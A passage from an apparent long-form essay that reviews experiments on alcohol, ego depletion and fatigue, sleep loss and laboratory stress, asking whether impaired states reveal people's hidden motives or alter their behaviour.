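Duke and Bègue suspected that alcohol reduces empathy and so makes people less averse to harming others. But, as in the study with hand stamps, the customers had chosen how much to drink, and people who care less about harm may drink more. The researchers also had no sober answers from the same customers for comparison. A writer at the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money suggested that drunk people may favor pushing because it is the bold choice. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, makes a similar point. Alcohol might weaken people's respect for moral rules or their reluctance to act, and either change would make their answers look more utilitarian even if they cared no more about the number of lives saved.

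Francis, Gummerum and colleagues (2019) studied the question in the laboratory in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*. They randomly assigned 48 psychology students to drink a placebo, a low dose of vodka or a high dose. The students read a dilemma similar to the footbridge one and said whether the harmful act was acceptable and whether they would do it. They also stood on the footbridge in virtual reality, where they had ten seconds to push the man with a joystick or do nothing.

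| Number choosing to sacrifice one person | Placebo (16 people) | Low dose (16) | High dose (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged it acceptable | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Said they would do it | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pushed the man in virtual reality | 12 | 11 | 11 |

None of the differences between the groups was reliable. If anything, the drinkers were less willing to sacrifice someone, which is the opposite of the pattern in the bars.

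After the high dose of alcohol, the students felt less positive about happy faces than they had before drinking (d = 1.29) and less negative about sad ones (d = 0.87). Students who scored high on psychopathic traits had responded similarly while sober. But the drinkers' ratings of other people's pain didn't change, and changes in their responses to faces didn't predict their moral choices. A drug can therefore blunt one kind of emotional response without changing what people decide, at least in this task.

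With only 16 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a large effect. In virtual reality, the high-dose group pushed the man 6 percentage points less often than the placebo group, but an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 points less often to 25 points more often. For the written dilemma, the researchers would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the high dose had raised approval from 25 percent to about 72 percent. The high dose was also weak in practice, with blood alcohol peaking at an average of only 0.03 percent. That is a third of the level Winograd and colleagues aimed for, and some of the customers in Grenoble had reached 0.16 percent.

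The experiment also may not have compared the same people drunk and sober. Its abstract says that participants did the moral tasks before and after drinking, but the detailed procedure includes these tasks only after drinking. If the procedure is right, the study compares drinkers with other people and can't support The Next Web's published claim that individuals made the same choice drunk as they had made sober.

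In *The effects of alcohol on heart rate and evaluation of actions in moral dilemma*, Arutyunova and colleagues (2017) gave 40 volunteers a set of dilemmas in two sessions, one after juice with vodka and one after juice with water, and found no significant difference between the sessions. This more direct comparison avoids the problem that heavy drinkers may differ from light ones to begin with. However, the sample was small and there was no placebo.

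The best evidence on averages comes from the study of 329 people in Poland, who in some cases wanted less money to break moral norms after a drink. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also asked them whether they would push the man in the footbridge dilemma, on a scale where 7 meant they definitely would. The average answer was 2.62 in the control group, 3.12 in the alcohol group and 3.31 in the placebo group, and the differences were not reliable. The placebo group had the highest average after drinking only juice, so there is little reason to think that alcohol released a hidden willingness to kill.

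In the virtual-reality experiment, students' choices depended far more on whether they answered on paper or acted in the simulation than on alcohol. Only 8 of the 48 students judged the sacrifice acceptable on paper, but 34 used the joystick to push the man, so at least 26 did so despite judging a comparable act unacceptable. People can act against their stated opinions even when sober, so a mismatch between a sober questionnaire and a drunken act may have nothing to do with alcohol.

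### Who becomes aggressive

Studies of aggression come closer to showing that differences between people when sober affect how they behave when drunk. In *Failure to Consider Future Consequences Increases the Effects of Alcohol on Aggression*, Bushman, Giancola and colleagues (2012) first gave 495 social drinkers a questionnaire about how far they think ahead, including an item about satisfying immediate concerns and letting the future take care of itself. Half then drank alcohol and half a placebo, and all of them played a shock game like the one in the distraction studies.

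People who cared little about consequences chose longer and stronger shocks. According to Scientific American, those who were sober were only slightly more aggressive than other sober participants, but those who were drunk were by far the most aggressive people in the study. Bushman told Ohio State University that someone who weighs consequences carefully is unlikely to become more aggressive than usual when drunk. The questionnaire people completed while sober therefore helped predict whom alcohol would make more aggressive, a difference that an average for all drinkers would have hidden.

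Suppose careful people choose shocks of strength 2 when sober and present-focused people choose 3. If they choose 2 and 7 when drunk, alcohol has affected only the second group. If they choose 4 and 6, alcohol has doubled both groups' aggression, and the difference between them has still grown from 1 to 2. Researchers could use "amplification" to mean either pattern. Bushman's remark about careful people fits the first pattern better.

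In either case, the questionnaire asked about attention to consequences, which is closer to measuring restraint than hostility. The people who gave the strongest shocks may therefore have had weak restraint, like Clara, rather than deep malice. The result supports the degrading reading at least as well as the revealing one. Bushman attributed the result to alcohol myopia.

Trait aggression, a stable tendency to respond with anger or violence, is a better candidate for an existing motive. In *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition*, Eastwood, Penton-Voak and colleagues (2020) call it well established that people high in this trait are more aggressive than others when provoked after drinking. They add that only a small proportion of drinkers reliably become aggressive. Physically aggressive men also took more revenge in the hot sauce experiment, though alcohol had no effect.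 But anger questionnaires cover both how much anger people feel and how they control it, so a high score may reflect a strong impulse, weak restraint or both.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the same 88 people after alcohol and after a placebo, at least a week apart. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about expressing anger, and half low. After alcohol, participants were worse at recognizing emotions in faces, particularly sadness and fear. These expressions normally discourage aggression because they show that the other person is submitting or in distress. This gives some support to the colleague who thought Martin was too drunk to notice Ruth's face.

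### Testing for motives that people don't report

These experiments use traits that people openly admit to on a questionnaire, so they provide little evidence about hidden motives. In *Impulses Got the Better of Me*, Hofmann and Friese (2008) used a less direct measure, a sorting task that estimated people's automatic attitudes to candy. Faster responses when candy was paired with pleasant words suggested a more positive immediate reaction. Participants then had a drink with or without alcohol and tasted candy. Automatic attitudes were a better predictor of how much people ate in the alcohol group than in the sober group.

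This is close to the evidence needed to show that intoxication reveals true motives, because a measure of people's immediate reactions predicted their behavior better after they had been drinking. But an automatic liking for candy isn't necessarily a secret, and a person's wish to eat less candy is at least as much her own. Alcohol myopia could also explain the result, since the candy was in front of the participants, while they had to recall their reasons for eating less of it.

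The finding also needs to be replicated, because experiments estimate differences between correlations very imprecisely. With 40 people in each group, the difference between a correlation of 0.5 among drinkers and 0.1 among sober people would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). No independent researchers appear to have directly replicated the experiment with alcohol. Related experiments by the same researchers weakened self-control with tiring or distracting tasks, so they cannot confirm an effect of alcohol.

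### What alcohol amplifies

Alcohol can amplify differences that already exist between people, and this is the best-supported part of the revealing reading. Some drinkers become more aggressive than others, and researchers can partly predict which ones from the answers people give when sober. This counts against the strongest form of the altering reading, on which anyone might become hostile after enough drinks.

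One drunken insult still isn't enough to conclude with confidence that someone is impulsive. Suppose 20 of 100 guests are impulsive and 80 are careful. After six drinks, 6 of the impulsive guests and 4 of the careful ones insult somebody. An impulsive guest is six times as likely to do it (30 percent against 5 percent), yet 4 of the 10 guests who do are normally careful. A stranger who learns that Martin insulted someone should raise their estimate of the chance that he is impulsive from 20 to 60 percent. Ruth has worked with him for years and already has much better evidence of whether he is.

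Alcohol's amplifying effect doesn't establish whether a man who insults a colleague while drunk envies her. The insult could be the same whether alcohol magnified a difference in envy, in restraint or in how well people read a face. None of these experiments measured what someone privately felt about a particular colleague and then observed how he treated her after drinking.

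## Fatigue experiments and the failed replications of ego depletion

Martin might have insulted Ruth while sober, at the end of a fourteen-hour day. His friends would probably say he was too tired to be polite, which assumes that politeness takes effort and that the long day had left him with little to spare. For more than a decade, many psychologists thought laboratory experiments had shown that self-control tires in this way, until they tried to repeat those experiments on a large scale.

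### Radishes, chocolates and a second task

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls that older research led him to suspect that self-control depends on some kind of energy and fails when the energy runs low. Navy personnel watching sonar screens could not stay attentive indefinitely, even though missing a submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

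Ego depletion is the proposed drop in self-control after a person has already used it. According to Baumeister and Vohs (2016), the name is a homage to Freud, who thought of the self as made partly of energy. To test for the effect, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998), in *Ego depletion*, gave people two unrelated tasks in a row. In the first experiment, participants who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had nothing to resist. In another, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at anagrams.

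Resisting chocolate has little in common with solving a puzzle, so when people who have resisted chocolate give up sooner on a puzzle, it suggests that both tasks draw on the same supply of self-control. If self-control instead worked like a program that takes time to start up, resisting chocolate should have improved their performance on the puzzle. But giving up early is an ambiguous sign of weak willpower, because the puzzle was impossible and quitting was the sensible thing to do.

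Baumeister later revised the theory because depleted people could still perform well when he offered them a good incentive. He concluded that they had been saving their remaining energy rather than running out of it. Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the brain monitors how fast it is using energy and cuts back well before the supply is gone.

In the threshold example, a long day would weaken Martin's restraint just as six drinks did. The revealing and degrading readings both assume that restraint weakens, so even a reliable depletion effect wouldn't show which reading is right.

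### How 83 studies could mislead

Hagger, Wood and colleagues (2010) combined 83 studies in a meta-analysis, *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* reports that the average effect was d = 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67. That narrow interval made the question seem settled. At the average effect size, the average depleted person does worse than about 73 percent of the control group.

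A meta-analysis of published studies can give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose that resisting chocolate has no effect on later self-control, and that laboratories publish only statistically significant results in the predicted direction. By chance, about 25 of every 1,000 experiments will produce such a result. In a small experiment, only a large difference between the groups is significant, so every published effect will be large.

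| People in each group | Smallest d that counts as significant | Average d among published results |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Averaging the published experiments with 25 people per group would give an effect slightly larger than the one in the 2010 meta-analysis, although the true effect is zero. The table also shows that the published effect is about half as large when experiments have four times as many people. If the trend continues, the effect would approach zero as experiments grow. This is a clue to the problem, because small and large experiments would agree on average if the effect were real and there were no selection.

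Carter and McCullough found strong signs of this pattern in the studies from the 2010 meta-analysis. Their corrected estimates ranged from −0.10 to 0.50, depending on the correction method. In 2015, they and colleagues analyzed 116 experiments, including unpublished ones, and obtained corrected estimates from −0.27 to 0.24. The lowest estimate would mean that using self-control improves it. Both extremes differed reliably from zero, in opposite directions, so the corrections are too crude to show the true effect, though they do show that 0.62 is almost certainly too high.

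Baumeister replies that if chance explained the published findings, just as many published studies would show people performing better when depleted, and almost none do. This argument works only if researchers publish whatever they find. Researchers who expect depletion and find the reverse may well assume that something went wrong and leave the result unpublished.

His argument is stronger if it is about numbers. At 25 false positives per 1,000 experiments, it would take 8,000 experiments to produce 200, and it is hard to believe that so many failed experiments went unpublished. However, researchers can also produce more false positives by trying several outcome measures, or by deciding which participants to exclude after seeing the data. If such choices raised the rate to 20 percent, 1,000 experiments would be enough. We therefore can't tell from the published studies whether the effect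 is small or absent.

### Four large replications

In a preregistered replication, researchers commit to a procedure and an analysis in advance, which makes chance findings less likely. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) organized the first large one, reported in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Both had worked on the 2010 meta-analysis, so they were testing their own published conclusion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, participants pressed a button when a word on the screen contained the letter "e", but those in the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near a vowel. Everyone then saw rows of three digits and had to identify the one that differed, which is harder in a row like 112 because the 2 is in third place.

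*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) used a Stroop task in which participants named the color that each of 256 words was printed in. The word usually spelled a different color, such as "blue" printed in red. The participants then had to ignore a sign flashing on one side of the screen to see a letter that appeared briefly on the other.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked specialists which tasks would test the effect most fairly. Some laboratories had people cross out letters under complicated rules and then try to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. Others had people write a story without the letters A and N, then answer questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego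 Depletion*, made the first task several times longer. Their participants spent over half an hour resisting distraction by flashing signs, then did a go/no-go test, in which they had to respond quickly to some signals and hold back at others.

| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Tiring task | d (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | Brief letter task on a computer | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
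| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 256 color words, about 7 minutes | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 8 minutes of crossing out letters, or 5 minutes of writing | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 samples | 2,078 | 30 to 40 minutes of resisting flashing signs | 0.31 to 0.35 |

A d of 0.06 means that the average person in the depletion group did worse than about 52 percent of the control group, barely more than the 50 percent expected if depletion had no effect. In the first replication, according to Discover Magazine, two laboratories found significant depletion and a third found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

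Critics blamed the first replication's failure on its task. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that in the original letter task people first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to break it. The first replication left out the step that formed the habit. Vohs and colleagues restored it by having everyone cross out every "e" for seven minutes before the depletion group received new rules. That group then gave up on the figures slightly sooner (d = 0.15), but the combined score for time and number of attempts did not differ reliably between the groups (d = 0.12).

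People who had to avoid two common letters in the writing task rated it as far more demanding than those who wrote freely (d 3.09). The difference was much smaller for the letter-crossing task (d 0.46). Yet the people who avoided letters did no worse afterwards at guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon (d 0.01). If effort uses up a resource, the writing task should have impaired self-control more than the letter-crossing task. Perhaps such guessing is a poor measure of self-control, though the specialists had chosen it.

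Baumeister says that failed replications usually don't deplete their participants, so they don't test the theory. Some evidence supports him. In the study by Vohs and colleagues, the depletion groups rated their fatigue at 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the control groups at 2.89, so five or eight minutes of work had barely tired them. Exploratory analyses also suggested a larger effect among people who felt more tired. But if a few minutes of crossing out letters are too weak to deplete anyone, a few minutes of resisting chocolate probably were too, and the theory would lose the support of many of the experiments that made it famous.

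He also complains that an editor had the study's negative result featured and its positive one relegated to a supplement. The published abstract reports both. The main analysis excluded 30 percent of the participants under rules fixed in advance and found d = 0.06, while an analysis of all participants found a statistically significant d = 0.08. Both effects are tiny, so it matters little which figure is right.

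These replications also tested a version of the scripted reading, which some earlier research had suggested: that hard tasks deplete mainly people who believe that willpower runs out. Vohs and colleagues found no sign that this belief mattered. Dang and colleagues (2021) found that the belief was related to the effect on errors in only one of the 12 laboratories. People may well have a script for being tired, but it does not seem to explain the small amount of depletion that these experiments found.

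### Vindication or ordinary fatigue

Baumeister considers the 2025 result a vindication. He calls it one of the largest effects found in any multi-laboratory replication in social psychology, and he counts two complete successes and two partial ones for ego depletion. The other complete success seems to be the 2021 study by Dang and colleagues, which he says "worked beautifully". That study found an effect of 0.10, about a sixth of the 2010 average.

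In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the new result and calls it about as convincing as results in psychology get, but he denies that it supports the old theory. Its supporters had claimed that ego depletion was different from fatigue and that a few minutes of self-control could bring it on. Research on fatigue goes back more than a century and usually finds effects after hours of effort. In Inzlicht's view, Dang and colleagues got their result by making the task long enough to tire people out.

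He therefore thinks that most of the roughly 1,000 published depletion studies are "still dead". They used brief tasks to draw conclusions about prejudice, impulse buying and much else, and researchers would have to test each conclusion again. He estimates that an experiment would need about 320 participants to have a good chance of detecting even the 2025 effect. With 25 people in each group, the chance would be only about one in five.

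The two men disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both cite evidence that health workers wash their hands less often as a shift goes on, and that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. Baumeister himself now calls ego depletion a kind of fatigue. Their remaining dispute is whether self-control has its own supply of energy. To settle it, an experiment would have to compare a long task that requires self-control with an equally exhausting one that doesn't. If both made people worse at controlling themselves, there would be no reason to believe in a separate supply.

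The evidence so far favors Inzlicht. A moderate effect after half an hour supports the everyday belief that tired people have less self-control, but it doesn't show that small acts of restraint use up willpower. Someone who explains Martin's insult by saying that he had been polite all through dinner is relying on the part of the theory that failed to replicate.

The doctors' behavior is also a reason not to infer hidden motives from what people do when tired. A doctor who gives in to a patient's request for antibiotics at five o'clock is unlikely to have wanted to prescribe them all along. Refusing means arguing with the patient, which the tired doctor no longer wants to do.

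### Less able or less willing

According to Inzlicht, the leading theories of fatigue are about motivation. In these theories, tired people are still able to make an effort but become less willing to. Dang and colleagues (2021) summarize a version that Inzlicht and Schmeichel proposed in 2012. In that version, self-control is unpleasant, and as the unpleasantness builds up, people try harder to avoid it and care more about rewards that feel good.

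The difference matters for Martin, who is now exhausted but sober. Again using invented numbers, suppose his envy still has a strength of 3 and his restraint a strength of 5. If fatigue makes him less able to hold back, suppose that only 0.4 of his restraint works. If it makes him less willing, suppose instead that the effort of keeping quiet takes 3 points off his reason to do so. Then his boss sits down at the table, which gives him another 2 points of reason to keep quiet.

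| | Boss absent | Boss present |
|---|---|---|
| Less able | 0.4 × 5 = 2, below 3: insults Ruth | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, below 3: insults Ruth |
| Less willing | 5 − 3 = 2, below 3: insults Ruth | 7 − 3 = 4, above 3: says nothing |

A strong enough reason would keep Martin quiet on either account, but a smaller one would do if he is less willing to hold back than if he is less able to. Baumeister's finding that incentives restore the performance of depleted people fits this pattern, and is harder to explain if they have run out of something. But much of the evidence on incentives comes from the same kind of brief experiment that failed to replicate.

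Vohs and colleagues tested the motivational account by asking people how motivated they had been during the second task. The depletion groups reported no less motivation than the control groups (5.25 versus 5.14 out of 7). This is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because the depletion groups showed almost no loss of self-control on the second task, leaving little for a drop in motivation to explain.

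If the motivational account is right, a tired lapse does reveal something about a person's motives. Martin could have kept quiet but decided, perhaps without much thought, that it wasn't worth the trouble. Ruth might reasonably mind that more than a failure he couldn't help. But she learns only how much effort he will make for her at the end of a terrible day. The deciding motive was his wish to stop trying, which nearly everyone has after fourteen hours of work. That wish was weaker that morning, so on this account fatigue partly changes a person's motives as well as revealing them.

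### Aggression after 45 minutes of self-control

Most depletion experiments measure reaction times or performance on puzzles and digit tasks, which have little to do with how people treat each other. Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024) suspected that the usual tiring task, at about ten minutes, was too short to have a consistent effect. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, they used a longer one and then had people play games for real rewards.

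Ordali and colleagues tested 44 people while recording their brain activity, then repeated the behavioral part of the experiment with 403 others. For about 45 minutes, the fatigue group suppressed their emotions, gave deliberately false responses and did a Stroop task. The comparison group did similar tasks that they could complete largely automatically. Everyone then played several anonymous games once each, so nobody had to worry about their reputation.

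The clearest result came from a game called Hawk and Dove, in which two people each choose between a peaceful and an aggressive option. In an invented example with the same structure, two peaceful players get 3 euros each, and two aggressive players get nothing. If only one player is aggressive, that player gets 5 euros and the peaceful one gets 1.

In the first sample, 86 percent of the comparison group chose peace, against 41 percent of the fatigue group (p = 0.0017). If the groups were equal in size, that is 19 of 22 people against 9 of 22. The difference is 45 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval from 20 to 71, so the true effect could be much smaller. The result remains significant after correction for the ten tests the researchers ran. The fatigue group was again less peaceful in the sample of 403 (p < 0.001), which makes a chance result unlikely.

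In a *public goods game*, players decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In this version, they could then punish one another. Tired players in the larger sample were also less likely to punish those who had failed to contribute and more likely to punish somebody at random, though the total amount of punishment did not change.

Tired people were no stingier in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then both players usually get nothing. Tired people made similar offers in this game and refused similar ones. They also contributed about as much to the common fund.

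The groups also did not differ in accuracy or speed on a go/no-go test. Ordali and colleagues suggest that people were still learning the test, and that practice may have cancelled the effect of fatigue. That is possible, but Dang and colleagues (2025) found clearly worse performance on the same kind of test after a slightly shorter period of work. If their effect applied here, a sample of 403 would have had roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting it. People therefore became more aggressive in one game without measurably losing the ability to hold back, which is hard to explain if the aggression was an impulse that weakened self-control failed to stop.

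Ordali and colleagues offer another explanation, based on brain recordings. After the tasks, the fatigue group showed a larger increase in slow *delta waves* over the front of the brain. These waves are typical of deep sleep, but they can also appear in one part of an awake brain after that part has worked for a long time. The researchers suggest that frontal areas involved in self-control were, in a sense, partly asleep. People with a larger increase were more likely to choose the aggressive option, though this is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.04), and the researchers say they haven't shown that the waves caused the choices.

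The fatigue group did not report feeling more tired or sleepy than the comparison group. Ordali and colleagues take this as evidence against general weariness and for a local effect on self-control. They admit that they had no comparison group doing equally demanding work of another kind, which is needed to address the dispute between Baumeister and Inzlicht.

### Lost sleep and hurried choices

Slow waves also increase across the brain when people go without sleep, so Ordali and colleagues think their explanation may extend to sleep loss. Ben Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, ran three studies of how sleep loss affects people's willingness to help. In the first, a laboratory study, 24 people said how willing they would be to help others in everyday situations, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. They were less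 willing when they had not slept. In the second, which followed more than 100 people for several days, participants were less inclined to help after a night of poor sleep.

The third study used records of more than three million charitable donations in the United States. Donations fell by about 10 percent in the days after the clocks went forward and people lost an hour of sleep, but not in places that don't change their clocks. Changing the clocks disrupts more than sleep, so these records are weaker evidence than the laboratory study that sleep loss was the cause. But they cover real gifts, whereas the laboratory study relied on what people said they would do.

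Comparing the same people after different nights rules out the explanation that unkind people simply sleep badly, but it doesn't show that sleep loss reveals their true motives. Most people aren't pretending to care when they help others while rested. Noticing that someone needs help takes attention, and helping takes energy, and sleep loss reduces both. A parent who ignores a crying child at four in the morning, after already getting up three times, hasn't shown that the earlier care was insincere.

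Researchers can also limit people's chance to control themselves by making them decide quickly. If generosity takes effort, people under time pressure should be more selfish, but if selfishness comes from calculation, they should be more generous. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more in a public goods game than people who had to wait. They concluded that cooperation is often the intuitive response. Later findings were mixed. Ordali and colleagues cite an experiment by Capraro and Cococcioni in which extreme time pressure favored selfish choices.

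In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. Among all participants, hurried people contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference. But about two thirds of the hurried group had missed the ten-second deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis did, the hurried people seemed more generous by about 10 percentage points.

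This second figure can arise even if hurry changes nobody's mind. Suppose that, of 100 hurried people, 50 mean to share their money and 50 mean to keep it, and that 24 of the sharers but only 10 of the others answer in time. Sharers then make up 71 percent of the 34 who met the deadline. Hurry seems to have made people generous, but only because the analysis excluded more of those who meant to keep their money. The full comparison avoids this problem, but it may underestimate the effect of real haste because so many of the people told to hurry took their time. The replication does not support the idea that people are kinder, or more selfish, on first impulse.

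### Looking for one motive

If fatigue reveals a hidden motive, the same motive should appear across different situations. Greed and hostility are the obvious candidates, and the wish to save effort is a third under the motivational account.

| Finding | Greed | Hostility | Saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired people choose the aggressive option more often | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| They keep no more money in the dictator game | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
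| They refuse no more offers in the ultimatum game | Unclear | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| They punish free riders less and random players more | Doesn't fit | Partly fits | Fits |
| Sleepless people are less willing to help | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A player might choose aggression in Hawk and Dove for the money rather than out of hostility. With the invented payoffs, if 86 percent of the other players are peaceful, aggression earns 4.30 euros on average and peace earns 2.72. But a greedy player would also keep more in the dictator game, where nobody can retaliate, and the tired players didn't. In the first sample, the two groups also had similar expectations of how others would behave.

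The evidence that fatigue reveals hidden hostility is no stronger. In the ultimatum game, players can punish someone who makes a stingy offer by refusing it. Tired people did not refuse such offers more often than anyone else, and they did not punish more in total. The only change was that they became less careful about whom they punished.

The wish to save effort explains this carelessness well, since finding out who deserves punishment takes thought and picking someone at random doesn't. It also fits the sleepless people's unwillingness to help. It doesn't clearly explain the aggression, because choosing peace takes no more effort. Ordali and colleagues suggest that Hawk and Dove is so simple that changes in people's thinking show up more easily than in a complicated game, but this doesn't explain why the change was toward aggression.

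A single motive could still be involved if its effect in the other games was small. With about 200 people in each group, the larger experiment would often have missed an effect below d = 0.28, so tired people may be slightly greedier even if the dictator game did not detect it. But a motive that has so little effect when people divide money freely is a poor explanation for a large change when they compete for it.

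These results fit the degrading reading better than the revealing one, because tired people's behavior depended heavily on which game they were playing. But the degrading reading also predicts weaker inhibition, which Ordali and colleagues did not find. The day after the experiment, they sent participants questionnaires about aggressiveness, empathy and impulsiveness. If fatigue mainly releases hostility that people already have, the tired players who chose aggression should describe themselves as more aggressive than the others do. If they don't, either the situation caused the hostility or the players weren't hostile.

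## Laboratory stress and how people then treat others

Suppose Martin is sober and well rested, but ten minutes ago he gave a disastrous presentation to the company's board. If Ruth asks him for help with a report and he snaps at her, someone will probably say that the pressure brought out his resentment. Acute stress is a short bodily and mental reaction to a threat or a demanding evaluation. Researchers can produce it in most volunteers and then watch how they treat other people.

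### A job interview with no job

The usual method is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, describe as a mock job interview. A participant gets three minutes to prepare. He then spends five minutes telling two or three interviewers in white lab coats why he is the best candidate for his dream job, and another five repeatedly subtracting 17, starting from 2023. The interviewers don't smile, nod or comment. A camera films him, and the experimenters tell him that they will evaluate his performance and analyze his voice.

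According to Margittai (2018), noradrenaline rises first, followed by cortisol, which has some quick effects and then slower ones that work through the genes. The test raises cortisol to two or three times the level in unstressed people, but only in about 70 to 80 percent of participants. This reduces the measured difference between groups. For example, if stress changed behavior by d = 0.40 in the 75 percent who reacted and not at all in the rest, the groups would differ by only 0.30.

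In the control version, the participant stands and talks aloud about a film, a novel or a holiday, then does simple addition, with no interviewers and no camera. Almost nobody becomes stressed. Researchers call this the placebo version, but unlike a placebo drink, which makes people believe they have drunk alcohol, it doesn't make people believe they are under stress. Comparing the two versions therefore can't separate the effects of stress from those of people's beliefs about stress, so these experiments provide little evidence for or against the scripted reading.

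### Small sums and strangers

Biologists have long described the response to danger as *fight or flight*, which might suggest that stressed people will be hostile or avoid others. To test this, von Dawans and Heinrichs (2012), in *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity*, put male students in Zurich through a group version of the Trier test or its control version. Right after the speech and again after the arithmetic, the men made choices for real money. Their partners were strangers who had not taken the test, so sympathy between people who had shared the stress couldn't influence the results.

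| Game | Choice | Example, in units of money |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Play safe, or rely on a stranger to repay | 14 each if safe. Otherwise 30 each if the stranger repays, or 0 and 60 if not |
| Trustworthiness | Repay a stranger's trust, or keep everything | 30 each, or 60 and 0 |
| Sharing | Share, or keep everything | 15 each, or 30 and 0 |
| Punishment | Accept an unfair offer, or cancel both payments | 2 and 48, or 0 each |
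| Risk | Choose a safer or a riskier gamble, alone | 27 or 23, against 52 or 4 |

The 34 stressed men trusted more, repaid trust more and shared more than the 33 men in the control group. They were no more likely to punish or to take the riskier gamble.

With these payoffs, a man who cares only about money should trust anyone whose chance of repaying him is above 47 percent, so the stressed men may simply have become more optimistic about strangers. Repaying trust and sharing are better evidence of generosity, because the partner could do nothing in return. But both were cheap, and sharing 15 units cost a man less than 40 centimes, since 100 units were worth 2.50 Swiss francs.

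The result held up at least partly in women. *Effects of acute stress on social behavior in women* (von Dawans, Ditzen and colleagues, 2019), which reports a similar experiment with 94 women, found that stress made them more trustworthy and more willing to share. By chance, the stress group had described themselves as less aggressive than the other women in a questionnaire a week earlier, so the researchers ran further analyses to adjust for this.

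These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that people are selfish underneath and that manners restrain their selfishness. If stress weakened that restraint, the stressed players should have kept more of the money.

### Generous, unchanged or less helpful

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress on Individuals' Prosocial Behaviors*, also found that stress increased generosity. Their 81 participants in China either gave the job-interview speech, without the arithmetic, or sat quietly for ten minutes, and then played the dictator game. Out of 100 tokens, the stressed group gave away 37.46 on average and the control group 29.41 (p = 0.047). The effect size was about d = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so the true effect could be large or practically zero. The stressed group may have given more because they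 had just been up and talking to people, rather than because they had been judged.

*Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* (Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 192 students in Tokyo. Stressed students gave a two-minute speech and did subtraction for 80 seconds in front of interviewers and fellow students, while the others read quietly. The dictator game measured altruism, and a social dilemma, in which players decide whether to pay toward a shared goal, measured cooperation. Stress had no reliable effect on either. The experiment had nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ying and colleagues reported, but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). The stressful tasks were also shorter than usual, though Veszteg and colleagues measured cortisol and separately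 analyzed the students who showed a cortisol response.

Helping someone with a report takes effort, unlike giving away tokens. Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues (2024), in *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, therefore had 91 men squeeze a handgrip for money, about half of them under stress. On each of 150 trials, a man could rest for 1 credit or squeeze at 30 to 70 percent of his full strength for up to 10 credits. He earned credits for himself on half the trials and for the next participant on the other half.

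Men in the control group were about as willing to work for Thomas as for themselves when the work was easy, and favored themselves only when it was hard. The stressed men favored themselves even at the two easiest levels. They could still do the work. When they chose to squeeze, they reached the required force 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent in the control group.

Forbes and colleagues calculated the value of each offer as the reward minus K × effort², where K is how much a man minds effort. Each man has one K for himself and another for Thomas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0.1 higher for Thomas. An offer to earn credits for Thomas is worth 0.1 credits less than the same offer for oneself at effort level 1, but 2.5 credits less at level 5, so the favoritism is noticeable only when the work is hard. If stress widened the gap in K to 0.5, the offer for Thomas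 would be worth 2 credits less even at level 2. A man like this minds effort more when somebody else gets the reward, as a tired person might, but he doesn't want Thomas's money or wish him harm.

The result in *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* depends on a complicated comparison between groups, recipients and levels of effort. One reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, doubted that the sample was large enough to test this reliably.

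### The average of 23 studies

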